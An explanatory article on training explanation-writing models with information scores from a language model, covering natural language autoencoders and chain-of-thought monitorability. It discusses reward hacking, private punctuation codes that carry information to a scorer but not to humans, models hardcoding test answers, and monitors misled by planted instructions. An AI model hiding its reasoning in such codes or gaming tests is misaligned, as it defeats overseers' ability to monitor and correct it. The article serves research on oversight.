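# What happens when explanations are trained to raise information scores computed by a language model

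## How a language model scores an explanation, and how another is trained on the score

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Researchers can use these probabilities to grade an explanation. They record the probability the model gives the right answer to a question, first without the explanation and then with it. If the probability rises, the explanation helped the model predict the answer. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used the size of this rise as a reward to train another model to write text. The text has included explanations of a decision, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers (its *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought), and descriptions of a model's internal state.

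People read these texts to find out what a model is doing and why, and other models read them to watch for misbehaviour, so the reward's effect on the text matters. One view is that it corrupts the text, because training rewards anything that changes the probability, whether or not a person could understand it. The other is that the text becomes more informative, because empty text gets no reward.

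The idea of grading an explanation by what a reader can predict from it is older than the practice of training on that grade. *The Explanation Game* (2020) describes a game in which a classifier makes a prediction, an explainer sends a message about it, and a layperson tries to name the prediction from the message. The grade is the share of rounds in which the layperson succeeds. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to describe their own behaviour, calls the same standard simulatability. If a model accurately states that it refuses a request exactly when the word "bomb" appears in it, the explanation is useful even though the policy is poor, because a reader can predict the refusals.

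A language model's probabilities allow a finer score than a count of right and wrong guesses. The *explainer* is the model that writes the text and is trained to score higher. The *scorer* is the language model whose predictions, given the text, yield the score. The *target* is what the scorer must predict: a label, a reference answer, the explainer's own output or an internal state. In the formulas, x is the input, z the explainer's text, y the target and q the scorer's probability.

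### The likelihood gain

The score for a single text is its *likelihood gain*, the rise in the log-probability of the target once the scorer has read the text:

gain = log q(y | x, z) − log q(y | x)

With base-2 logarithms, the gain is in bits, and a text that doubles the target's probability gains one bit. A text that leaves that probability unchanged has zero gain, and a misleading text that lowers it has a negative gain. Because no probability exceeds 1, the gain cannot exceed −log q(y | x), which is one bit for a label with two equally likely values.

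The essay *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio of the two probabilities as P(z | x, y) / P(z | x), which is how likely the explanation is given this particular target, divided by how likely it is overall. An explanation that fits either label equally well has a ratio of 1 and a gain of 0, so a text has to distinguish between the labels to score above 0. This is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but it creates a problem, because naming one of the labels distinguishes between them better than almost anything else a text could say.

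Over many inputs, the average gain estimates the conditional *mutual information* between text and target: how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the target, on average, for someone who already has the input. It is only an estimate, because the scorer's probabilities q differ from the true frequencies p. Write KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and is zero when they agree, and E for an average. Then

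average gain = I(Y; Z | X) − E KL( p(y|x,z) ‖ q(y|x,z) ) + E KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x) )

The middle term is the loss from the scorer's imperfect use of the text. The last term is the scorer's error without the text. Because this error is added, a text can have a positive gain without containing any information about the answer. For example, a scorer that tends to answer multiple-choice questions in full sentences will give the bare letter "B" a low probability. Any text that ends with an instruction to reply with one letter will raise the probability of the correct letter, even if it contains nothing about which letter is correct. *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method that uses reference answers to train reasoning, puts the words "The answer is" before the reference answer when measuring its probability, which the paper says makes the estimate more accurate. If the baseline q(y | x)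 is exact, the last term is zero and the average gain cannot exceed the mutual information.

### Information that a given reader can use

Mutual information takes no account of effort. An encrypted message has as much of it, with respect to the sender's plans, as the plain message has, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a class V of predictors. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average log-loss that any member of V achieves on the target without the text, and H_V(Y | Z) the lowest with it. *Usable information* is the difference:

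I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

A conditional version supplies the input x on both sides of the comparison. If V contains every possible predictor, the quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only realistic language-processing models, decrypting the encrypted text raises its usable information from roughly zero to a large amount. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it cannot create Shannon information. This suits explanations because a worked solution to a mathematics problem adds nothing that the problem did not already determine, yet it helps a reader with limited time predict the answer far better.

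*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) estimates the quantity by training two models, one that receives the input and one that does not, and comparing their losses. In principle, the average cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore the text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the value for a single example can still be negative, because reading the text may make a predictor that does well on average do worse on that example.

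Unlike a class of predictors, a scorer with fixed weights offers no better-adapted alternative when it uses an explanation badly, so even its average gain can be negative. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) had a model plan the next chapter of a novel and measured how much the plan helped a fixed model predict the real chapter. Before any training, the average improvement was −0.06%.

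Usable information depends on both the text and its reader. A higher score means that the text has become more useful to the model that scores it. Human readers are a different class of predictor, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the text also becomes more useful to them.

### Why squared error belongs to the same family

Some targets are lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, work with activations, the vectors that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Their *natural language autoencoder* is a pair of models: one describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from those words alone. The reward is minus the squared distance between the original vector h and the rebuilt vector ĥ(z). No probability appears in it, but one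 is easy to supply. Let ĥ(z) be the centre of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread σ. Then

−log q(h | z) = ‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / 2σ² + constant

and a smaller squared error is the same thing as a higher log-probability. (The authors scale activations to unit length, so strictly the matching distribution lies on a sphere, but squared error plays the same part in it.)

The link to mutual information is a bound that Barber and Agakov published in 2003 and that Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, set out alongside its later relatives:

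I(H; Z) ≥ entropy(H) + E log q(h | z)

Training doesn't change the model that produces the activations, so their entropy is fixed. Lowering the reconstruction error therefore raises a lower bound on the mutual information between activation and description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the error as the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for exact recovery. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, usable information equals this fraction multiplied by the total variance.

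This lower bound is slack because squared error reflects only information that changes the average of the activations that fit a description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best achievable squared error depends only on this average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, which is one bit of information. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best single guess is still zero and the description doesn't reduce the error.

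### What the explainer receives and what the scorer predicts

The published work uses this family of scores in four set-ups. The set-ups differ in what input the explainer gets, which determines the shortcuts it can take.

Some explainers receive both the question and the answer, and write why the answer holds. *REV* (2022) scores such explanations using conditional usable information. Lin and colleagues train on them, because explaining a known answer is often easier than finding it. Their prompt supplies the reference answer, asks for a first-person monologue that reads like genuine discovery, and forbids any hint that the writer had the answer beforehand. The reward is how much more this reasoning raises the log-probability of the reference answer than reasoning from the question alone does, with negative differences counted as zero. An explainer that has the answer can also leak it into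 the explanation.

**A reasoning trace scored on a reference answer.** The explainer sees only the question, and only the reward calculation uses the answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of the dataset's answer as the reward, both for mathematics and for long free-form answers. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) needs no questions. The model writes a short thought in the middle of an ordinary document, and the target is the document's next token (a word or piece of a word). The novel-planning experiment also belongs to this category, with the real chapter as the target. A trace that ends by stating the answer is acceptable in this setup, because the model had to work the answer out first.

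A reasoning trace can be scored without a reference answer, using the model's own output. The explainer writes a trace and then an output, and the score measures how much better this trace predicts this output than other traces for the same prompt do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use this score in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* to keep traces useful to a *monitor*, a model that reads the trace to predict some property of the output, such as whether the code it contains cheats on its tests. They sample 16 traces per prompt, take the log-probability of an output given its own trace, and subtract the log of the output's average probability across all 16 traces. Poole and colleagues show that an estimate of this form never exceeds the logarithm of the group size, so with 16 traces the score is at most 4 bits before any rescaling, however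 informative the trace is.

The autoencoder's explainer describes an activation, which it receives as a vector in its prompt in place of a word. The scorer receives only the description, with no x, so the description must contain all the information the scorer needs about the activation.

### The training loop

Training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and the reward for each one changes how likely the model is to produce it again. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a closely related method.

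1. The explainer receives an input and writes several texts for it, sampled at random so that they differ.
2. The scorer reads each text and assigns a probability to the target. One pass through the network per text suffices, because the target already exists.
3. The training program compares the scores within the group. It may subtract the group's mean and divide by the standard deviation, or compare each text with the mean of the others. The result is the text's *advantage*.
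4. The program adjusts the explainer so that the words of texts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of texts with a negative advantage less so. Then it moves to the next input.

The explainer gets one number per text, which doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. The number is also relative to the other texts in the group, so a weak text scores higher whenever the others are weaker, as Lin and colleagues note.

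When every text in a group has the same input and target, the baseline log q(y | x) is the same for all of them and cancels when their scores are compared. Training on the likelihood gain therefore produces the same updates as training on the plain log-probability. Hatamizadeh and colleagues subtract a baseline computed by a slowly updated copy of the model that writes no thought, and they credit the copy's lag with discouraging reward hacking (high scores without the intended skill). In their algorithm as printed, however, that baseline also cancels within each group. The baseline does matter when the reward is not a plain difference, as when Lin and colleagues replace negative gains with zero. It also matters when the target is the model's own output, because each trace in the group then comes with a different output. In that case, subtracting the baseline means that a trace gets no reward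 for an output that would have been probable whatever the trace.

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, offer a complete example with a two-way label. A person must decide whether a human or an AI wrote a passage, and the explainer supplies hints on what to look for. The scorer stands in for the person. It consists of a frozen language model and five small networks, which the authors fitted to decisions from a pool of 21,263 that 2,452 volunteers had made. For each passage the explainer writes 8 explanations, and the reward is 1 plus the log of the predicted probability that a person will decide correctly, with a floor at −5. The full objective is

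reward − β · KL( explainer ‖ reference model ) − γ · length

The middle part is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the explainer's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the explainer as it was before this training. The penalty discourages strange text but doesn't rule it out, because training still favors an odd phrase if it raises the reward by more than β times the divergence it causes.

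The other common safeguard is a *warm start*, a phase of supervised training on ordinary readable explanations before training on the score begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets and trained both halves of the autoencoder on them, which brought the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3–0.4. They added this phase after some early runs without it drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. They point out that the objective does not require the text to be readable.

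The choice of scorer matters as much as the formula. A *frozen* scorer keeps its weights throughout training, as in the work of Shu and colleagues. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026), on reasoning about images, freezes its scorer so that the scoring doesn't change during training. A *co-trained* scorer learns alongside the explainer. On every batch, the autoencoder's rebuilding half takes a training step to improve its reconstruction from the descriptions the explainer has just written. A *self-scoring* explainer computes its own reward, as in the work of Kwiatkowski and colleagues. Their update reinforces traces that made the reference answer likely and also trains the same network to predict that answer from its traces.

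In the earlier formula, co-training and self-scoring can shrink the loss from imperfect reading. A score may then rise because the text contains more information, or because the scorer has become better at reading it, including picking up things that no one else would notice. If the scorer is frozen, only the text can change, but the explainer has unlimited attempts to exploit the same weaknesses in the scorer.

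### A two-way label, worked through

Suppose the explainer receives a mixed film review and its correct label, "positive". The scorer, which is trained alongside the explainer, sees the review without the label and gives "positive" and "negative" a probability of 0.5 each. The explainer then writes three texts. The first is an honest explanation that the complaints all concern the first hour and that the reviewer recommends the film for its ending. The second is the single word "positive". The third is a bland sentence that ends in a semicolon. The explainer has come to use a semicolon for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones, and the scorer has learned to predict the label from this punctuation.

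| Text | Scorer's probability for "positive" | Gain in bits | Gain minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest explanation | 0.85 | 0.77 | −0.14 |
| Bare keyword | 0.98 | 0.97 | +0.06 |
| Agreed punctuation mark | 0.99 | 0.99 | +0.08 |

The honest explanation is good and scores more than three quarters of the available bit, but the update makes it less likely. Its score is only slightly below the group's mean, but if the program divides that difference by the group's standard deviation, about 0.10 here, the advantage becomes −1.4. The same text might have had the highest score in a group of only honest explanations.

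A *leak* is text that states or hints at the target label without explaining it. *RORA* (2024), a later metric for written explanations, starts from the problem that a bad explanation can score very high on conditional usable information by restating the label.

The semicolon is a *private code*, a pattern that carries information to the scorer but not to a human who reads the text for its ordinary meaning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) measures such codes by how much more usable information a reader who can decode the text gets than an equally capable reader who cannot. A reader who doesn't know the code gets nothing from the semicolon, so the gap is the full 0.99 bits. The gap for the keyword is about zero because anyone can read it.

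*Scorer exploitation* can occur without a shared convention. Suppose the co-trained scorer is replaced with a frozen one that, because of its training data, leans towards "positive" whenever a text contains an exclamation mark. An explainer that adds exclamation marks to its explanations of positive reviews will score well with this scorer but may gain nothing with another. Exploitation, like a private code, therefore makes an explanation's score depend on the reader, and swapping in a different scorer can expose either one. This test does not detect a leak, because every scorer can read the word "positive".

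## The case that training on the score corrupts explanations

In the film-review example, an honest explanation scored lower than a keyword and a punctuation mark. A more basic objection is that even a high-scoring explanation may not be true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise this objection to autoencoders that describe activations. A description scores well if the scorer can rebuild the activation from it, so it can identify the right activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

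### Picking out the target and describing it

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with checks by intervention, in which researchers change something inside a model and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Their standard for comparison is an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' analysis suggested that an internal feature associated with Texas became active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas explanation had been wrong, the swap would probably have failed, however convincing the explanation sounded.

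Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the benchmark has flaws. The features belong to a substitute model trained to imitate the original, so the explanation is partly about the substitute. But "Sacramento" came from the original model, which keeps the check at least partly independent. The method also takes a lot of human work for every prompt, and much of the appeal of autoencoders is that they avoid this work.

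In an autoencoder, the check consists of giving the explanation to the scorer. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two clauses. The first identifies the state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second characterises it as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause already gives the scorer everything it can use, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the rebuilt vector. A false clause that moves the vector to the same place as the true one scores just as well. An intervention could distinguish the true clause from the false one, because they imply different behaviour when someone alters the state.

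The paper calls a description sufficient if the scorer can recover the activation from it, and faithful if the role it attributes to the activation is the role the activation actually plays. It borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which the length of a stick in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to without explaining what a metre is.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating training as a game in which a speaker sends a message about one target and a listener rebuilds that target. The game includes no rival accounts, so a message earns no reward for ruling one out. But a person who uses the description for oversight must decide which of several accounts of the same activation is true. Two accounts that differ in a single claim are almost the same string, so a scorer that responds smoothly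 to wording will rebuild almost the same vector from both. Denamganaï therefore conjectures that descriptions can identify activations perfectly while being nearly useless for telling true accounts from false ones. The conjecture is unproven, and Denamganaï thinks the strongest version, in which practically every optimal autoencoder fails this way, is probably false because truth and reconstruction may go together in some data.

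Dingeto (2026) argues in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that the gap comes from the objective itself. If several versions of a claim lead to the same reconstruction, the objective scores them equally, whatever the model or its size, so adding false details that don't change the reconstruction doesn't lower the score.

The argument also applies to labels and reference answers, because the likelihood gain depends on the explanation only through the probability q(y | x, z). Two explanations that both bring this probability to 0.85 have the same gain, even if one misreports the film review. But unlike an autoencoder's scorer, which has nothing to compare the description with, this scorer also receives the review and may give less weight to an explanation that contradicts it.

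All this proves that a text can score well without being true, but not that training makes texts less true. Training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage a clause that has no effect on the score, so the clause's content depends largely on the warm start and the KL penalty. If true claims usually move the reconstruction closer to the target than false ones do, training will favour true claims. Only experiments can show how often trained descriptions contain false claims.

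### The reply from edited descriptions

Defenders can point out that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers rewrote a description, replacing the rabbit, "habit" and carrots with a mouse, "house" and cheese. They used the scorer to rebuild a vector from each version, then scaled the difference between the vectors and added it to the model's activation. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, although the steering worked only about half the time.

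Adding a mouse-like vector may only make the word "mouse" more likely. A second test avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model almost always gave an even one. The authors changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, an edit that doesn't mention odd numbers, and steered the model with the result. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that led to the choice. They also report that the behaviour is brittle and doesn't seem to replicate through the public version of the model.

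Šekrst and Geld accept these results but deny that they vindicate the score. They argue that in each case the changed word picks out a different region of activation space, and the scorer shifts to that region too. So the word designates a state that affects the output. That state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards a certain output, since all three would respond to the same push in the same way. Even the evidence that the word designates such a state came from observing the model's output, which the reward doesn't use.

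The last point is the strong one. The difficulty of telling a belief from a representation of the instructions affects their own benchmark too. The California swap shows that something Texas-like feeds into the answer, but people can still disagree about how to describe it. The edited descriptions do about as well as the Dallas experiment in this respect. But steering supports only the claims that were tested with it, and a high score doesn't extend that support to the rest of the text.

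Šekrst and Geld propose turning the method into a routine check. An auditor would edit a characterising clause and see whether the rebuilt activation moves. If it doesn't, the auditor labels the clause "unverified". If it does, the auditor steers the model with the difference and checks whether it behaves as the clause implies. This should work well for rhymes, but it's harder for a claim that the model believes it is being tested, because nobody can observe the belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims generally became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld answer that a state that only tracked how artificial the prompt looked would give the same result. Claims about hidden goals and strategic deception pose the same problem, and auditors most need descriptions they can trust in these cases.

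### What a rise in the score can consist of

Even someone who cares only about information has trouble interpreting the score, because it mixes three quantities. The formula for the average gain follows from one line of algebra. For any single case, with p again standing for the true frequencies,

log [q(y|x,z) / q(y|x)] = log [p(y|x,z) / p(y|x)] − log [p(y|x,z) / q(y|x,z)] + log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

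because the p's on the right cancel. Averaging over inputs, texts and targets gives

score = true conditional mutual information − scorer's error given the text + scorer's error without the text

In a hypothetical set of mixed film reviews, "positive" and "negative" are equally likely, but a badly biased scorer always gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 when it has no text. Its error is then 0.74 bits. In this example, the honest explanation would settle the label for a perfect reader and bring this scorer's probability for the correct label to 0.85.

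| Text | True information | Error given the text | Error without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both labels are equally common" | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Honest explanation | 1 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| Bare label | 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Punctuation code, scorer hasn't learned it | 1 | 1.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Punctuation code, scorer has learned it | 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.74 |

The first text is the same for every review and contains nothing about any of them, but it scores 0.74 bits because it corrects the scorer's bias. The score rises by 1.74 bits between the last two rows, even though the text is identical.

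**True information** rises when texts distinguish better between targets. That is an improvement if they do so by giving reasons, but the term is just as large for a bare label or for a code like the encrypted message of Xu and colleagues. When the target is the model's whole output, a reasoning trace could also become much more informative about variable names without becoming more informative about cheating. Anwar and colleagues show that the information a trace contains about the output is its information about the property a monitor looks for plus its information about everything else in the output.

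**The scorer's error given the text** is the term that falls when an explanation is fitted to the scorer, as with the exclamation marks in the earlier example. But not every reduction in this error is corruption. A worked solution written from the question alone has zero true conditional information about the reference answer, so its whole score comes from the two error terms. It differs from an exploit because it also reduces the errors of other readers.

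**The scorer's error without the text** is constant if the scorer is frozen and a dataset supplies the inputs and targets, so any rise in the average score comes from the other two terms. If the scorer is also trained, it may get worse at predicting without the text, which raises the score even though the texts are no better. This doesn't reward the explainer where the error cancels within a group, but it still inflates the gain that researchers report. When the target is the model's own output, the error can change even with a frozen scorer, because training changes the outputs.

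Anwar and colleagues prove that the inflation disappears if the baseline q(y | x) is the scorer's own average prediction across the explainer's texts. The baseline's error then can't exceed the average error given the text, so the score never exceeds the true information. A separately predicted baseline doesn't guarantee this. McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that each of the two log-losses overestimates the uncertainty it stands for, so their difference can be too high or too low.

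Researchers also can't always measure the true information separately to see which term changed. McAllester and Stratos prove that if a lower bound on information is computed from N samples, holds with 99% confidence and makes no assumptions about the data, it will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a million samples, that is about 47 bits. This limit doesn't matter for a two-way label, which carries at most one bit, but a description several hundred words long could contain far more than 47.

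The identity only splits the score into terms, so we can't use it to predict which term training will change. But it does show that a higher score doesn't by itself mean a better explanation.

### The texts that score highest

A text that states only the answer reaches the maximum possible gain in likelihood or comes very close. An explanation that gives reasons and then states the answer can match that score but can't beat it. If the score also penalizes length, as Shu and colleagues' does, the bare answer scores higher. Even an explanation made only of words selected from the input can reveal the label if the choice of words encodes it. An explainer that is given only the question has no answer to copy.

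For activations, the equivalent of copying is repeating the input. An activation is a fixed function of the text the model was reading, and the scorer used by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues starts as a copy of the layers that computed it. Quoting the whole text would therefore score very well but tell a reader nothing about how the model interpreted it. Some descriptions in their work do quote sentences word for word. The objective doesn't rule out quoting the full text, but the length limit does, because descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens and the input texts are longer.

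A model whose target is its own output can write that output into its reasoning trace. Anwar and colleagues conjecture that this isn't a stable solution, partly because the output isn't fully determined when the model writes the trace. That reason seems weak, since a model can draft the complete output in its trace and then repeat it. They also warn that training could make the outputs less varied instead of making the traces more informative. By their own definition, reducing variety too far should lower the score, because the information a trace contains about the output can't exceed the uncertainty about that output.

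The remaining possibility is that the explainer writes in code. The claim that nothing favours readable text holds for true information, and for a scorer that can learn whatever code the explainer uses. But a frozen language model was trained on ordinary human writing, and in the table a code it hasn't learned scores zero. Such a scorer therefore favours readable text on the whole, but only because of patterns it learned in training, which the explainer can exploit.

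The KL penalty changes which explainer is optimal. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible explainer writes each text with a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(reward/β). In the earlier film-review example, the bare keyword beat the honest explanation by 0.14 nats. If the reward is the gain in nats and β is 0.05, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the keyword against the honest explanation by about 17. If β is 0.01, it multiplies them by about 1.5 million. Suppose the reference model writes the keyword once for every thousand honest explanations. The keyword then stays rare in the first case but becomes about 1,500 times as common as the honest explanation in the second, so whether the penalised optimum is degenerate depends on the β that the researchers choose.

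Training may also stop long before it reaches any optimum. It can reinforce only texts that the explainer produces, so some failures are much easier to reach than others. An explainer with access to the label will soon write it by chance, and any competent scorer will reward it at once. A scorer rewards a code only if it has already learned that code, but a scorer trained alongside the explainer can learn one from an accidental pattern. If semicolons happen to be slightly more common in explanations of positive reviews, the scorer learns the association, using semicolons in those explanations raises their scores, and the imbalance grows.

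Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the fraction of variance explained rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size took many more steps than the last. It had reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of their runs, well short of exact recovery. They think enough optimisation would likely turn the descriptions into a code eventually, but they haven't seen this happen.

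## The case that training on the score makes explanations more informative

The argument for training on the score is that it discourages uninformative explanations, though it also risks rewarding keywords and codes. Suppose a model describes an honest general method in its reasoning trace but submits code that passes only the tests it has seen. If it writes the same trace when it solves the task properly, a monitor can't use the trace to tell the two cases apart. Such a trace also earns no score for predicting whether the code cheats, so a reward for information favours traces that differ when the outputs differ. Anwar and colleagues prove several theorems about when this reasoning holds.

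### What a monitor can gain from a trace

Their model is a graph with four variables. A prompt X leads to a reasoning trace Z, the prompt and the trace lead to an output O, and the prompt and the output determine a property Y, such as whether the code cheats. The scorer's target is now O, while Y is what the monitor is meant to detect. No arrow runs directly from the trace to the property, so someone who already has the prompt and the output learns nothing more about Y from the trace.

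Imagine two ideal monitors that know all the true probabilities. One reads only the prompt, and the other also reads the trace. Each names the most probable value of Y. If δ is the advantage in accuracy from reading the trace, then, with information in nats,

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The proof uses the fact that an ideal monitor's accuracy is the average probability of its best guess. Reading a trace can't raise that probability by more than the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits this sum to √(2 KL), where KL is the divergence between the probabilities with and without the trace. The average of this divergence over prompts and traces is the mutual information.

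The published bound on how much a trace can improve a monitor's accuracy could be halved to √(I/2), where I is the trace's information about cheating in nats. Probabilities add up to 1, so the total increase equals the total decrease, and no single probability can rise by more than half the sum of the absolute changes. A trace with 0.02 nats of information about cheating can therefore improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 20 under the published bound.

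A monitor needs far more information from the trace to reach high accuracy than moderate accuracy. For a yes-or-no property that is equally likely either way given the prompt, Anwar and colleagues calculate that the monitor needs at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90%, and 0.919 bits, out of a possible 1, for 99%. A monitor that must almost never be wrong therefore needs traces that leave little uncertainty about the property, and training that scores only the output doesn't reward the model for writing them.

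Their proposed reward measures information about the whole output, so nobody has to choose the property in advance or label examples of it. That is its main attraction for oversight, because auditors may not know which misbehaviour to look for. The two kinds of information are related by

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if a trace has no information about the output, it has none about any property of the output, and no monitor can gain from reading it. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring, but it isn't sufficient, because the last term may account for all of it. For example, a trace may correctly describe a recursive algorithm but omit whether the code will pass a large matrix by value, which determines whether the program overflows its stack.

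Another theorem comes closest to a guarantee. It applies when training only adds text to traces and this raises their information about the output. No property then becomes harder for an ideal monitor to predict, because the monitor can ignore the added text. At least one yes-or-no property becomes easier to predict, because new information about the output must help predict whether the output falls in some set, and membership in that set is itself a property.

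That property may be one that interests nobody, such as whether the program calls its counter "i". The premise that training only adds content is also a strong assumption, because reinforcement learning changes how likely whole traces are and nothing restricts it to additions. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that training could remove old content while adding new, and that a real monitor might find the added text harder to read.

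They also concede that, in the limit, the reward could push a trace to simply repeat the output. This isn't a failure under the theorems, because a trace that contains the whole output has all the information there is about every property, and no other trace would be more useful to an ideal monitor. But a person reading the trace would learn only what the output already shows.

Monitoring traces can work better than inspecting outputs because real monitors have limited ability, and a trace can contain more information that they can use. For example, "Let's just hardcode the expected values" is easier to recognise as cheating than the code that does it. By writing the trace, the model does some of the computation that the monitor would otherwise have to do. The favourable view depends on monitors being limited, because an ideal monitor of outputs would always be at least as accurate as an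 ideal monitor of traces, and an informative trace would at best repeat evidence already in the output.

### The errors of a real monitor

A real monitor has to estimate what the ideal one knows. Anwar and colleagues model it as working in two steps: it predicts the output from the trace, with probabilities q, and then judges whether such an output has the property, with probabilities v. Its accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), where

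ε ≤ E KL( p(o|x,z) ‖ q(o|x,z) ) + E KL( p(y|x,o) ‖ v(y|x,o) )

The first term, the *information gap*, is large when the monitor misinterprets what the trace implies about the output. For instance, a model might habitually write "take the usual route" before it cheats, and a monitor without this information would predict ordinary code. The other term, the *elicitation error*, is large when the monitor would misjudge the property even given the output, perhaps because its instructions define cheating vaguely.

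The information gap is zero when the monitor is a copy of the model. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain Stickland and Korbak's earlier finding that a model trained to write coded traces is its own best monitor. Anwar's group expects elicitation error to dominate for current models, which are poor at coded reasoning. Their examples of this error are monitors distracted by misleading rationalisations or hijacked by instructions planted in the text they read.

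This expectation fits poorly with their own proposal. In the bound, the elicitation error depends only on which outputs occur, so a clearer trace doesn't reduce it. A clearer trace can raise the ideal accuracy, from which the bound subtracts the errors. The reward also can't measure how hard a trace is for others to follow, because it uses the model's own probabilities, for which the information gap is zero. Even so, adding the reward in their training experiments kept a separate monitor more accurate on coding and mathematics tasks.

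The theorems also apply only to properties of the output. The graph doesn't include whether a model knows that it is in a test, or whether it has a goal that it hasn't acted on. Šekrst and Geld found that claims like these are also the hardest to check by intervention.

### Why the starting point matters

Nothing in the theorems requires a trace to be in readable English. The argument that it will stay readable depends on the model from which training starts. The earlier film-review calculation used the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β:

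π(z) ∝ π₀(z) · e^(score(z)/β)

where π₀ is the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting a derivative to zero. At the optimum, score(z) − β log(π(z)/π₀(z)) has the same value for every text. If it didn't, moving a little probability from a text with a low value to one with a high value would improve the total.

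For any two kinds of text, the odds at the optimum are therefore the starting odds times e^(difference in score/β). The table extends the film-review calculation to more values of β and adds an empty remark, which leaves the label's probability at 0.5. The honest explanation scores 0.531 nats more than the empty remark and 0.142 nats less than the keyword. Before training, it is again 1,000 times as likely as the keyword.

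| β | Odds of honest against empty text, multiplied by | Odds of keyword against honest text, multiplied by | Keyword at the optimum, compared with honest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.15 | about 870 times rarer |
| 0.1 | 200 | 4.2 | about 240 times rarer |
| 0.02 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 1,200 | 1.2 times as common |
| 0.01 | 10²³ | 1.5 million | about 1,500 times as common |

At β = 0.1, training strongly favours honest explanations over empty ones, and the keyword remains rare. So training won't necessarily produce a leak just because it scores higher. The keyword's advantage also shrinks as honest explanations improve. If they brought the label's probability to 0.95, the keyword would score only 0.031 nats more, and even at β = 0.01 it would still be about 45 times rarer than honest explanations.

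When true and false clauses score equally well, the penalty keeps their odds the same as in the reference model. If the reference model writes four true clauses for every false one, the optimum has the same ratio. The penalty preserves the truthfulness the warm start provided but doesn't increase it.

The same formula supports the critics when the penalty is weak. In the example, the keyword becomes more likely than the honest text once β falls below about 0.021. If the keyword starts out a million times rarer than the honest text, instead of a thousand, this threshold only halves, because it depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the penalty rules out a text completely only if the reference model gives it zero probability. Language models give almost every text some probability, so this offers little protection. As β approaches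 zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring texts that have not been ruled out.

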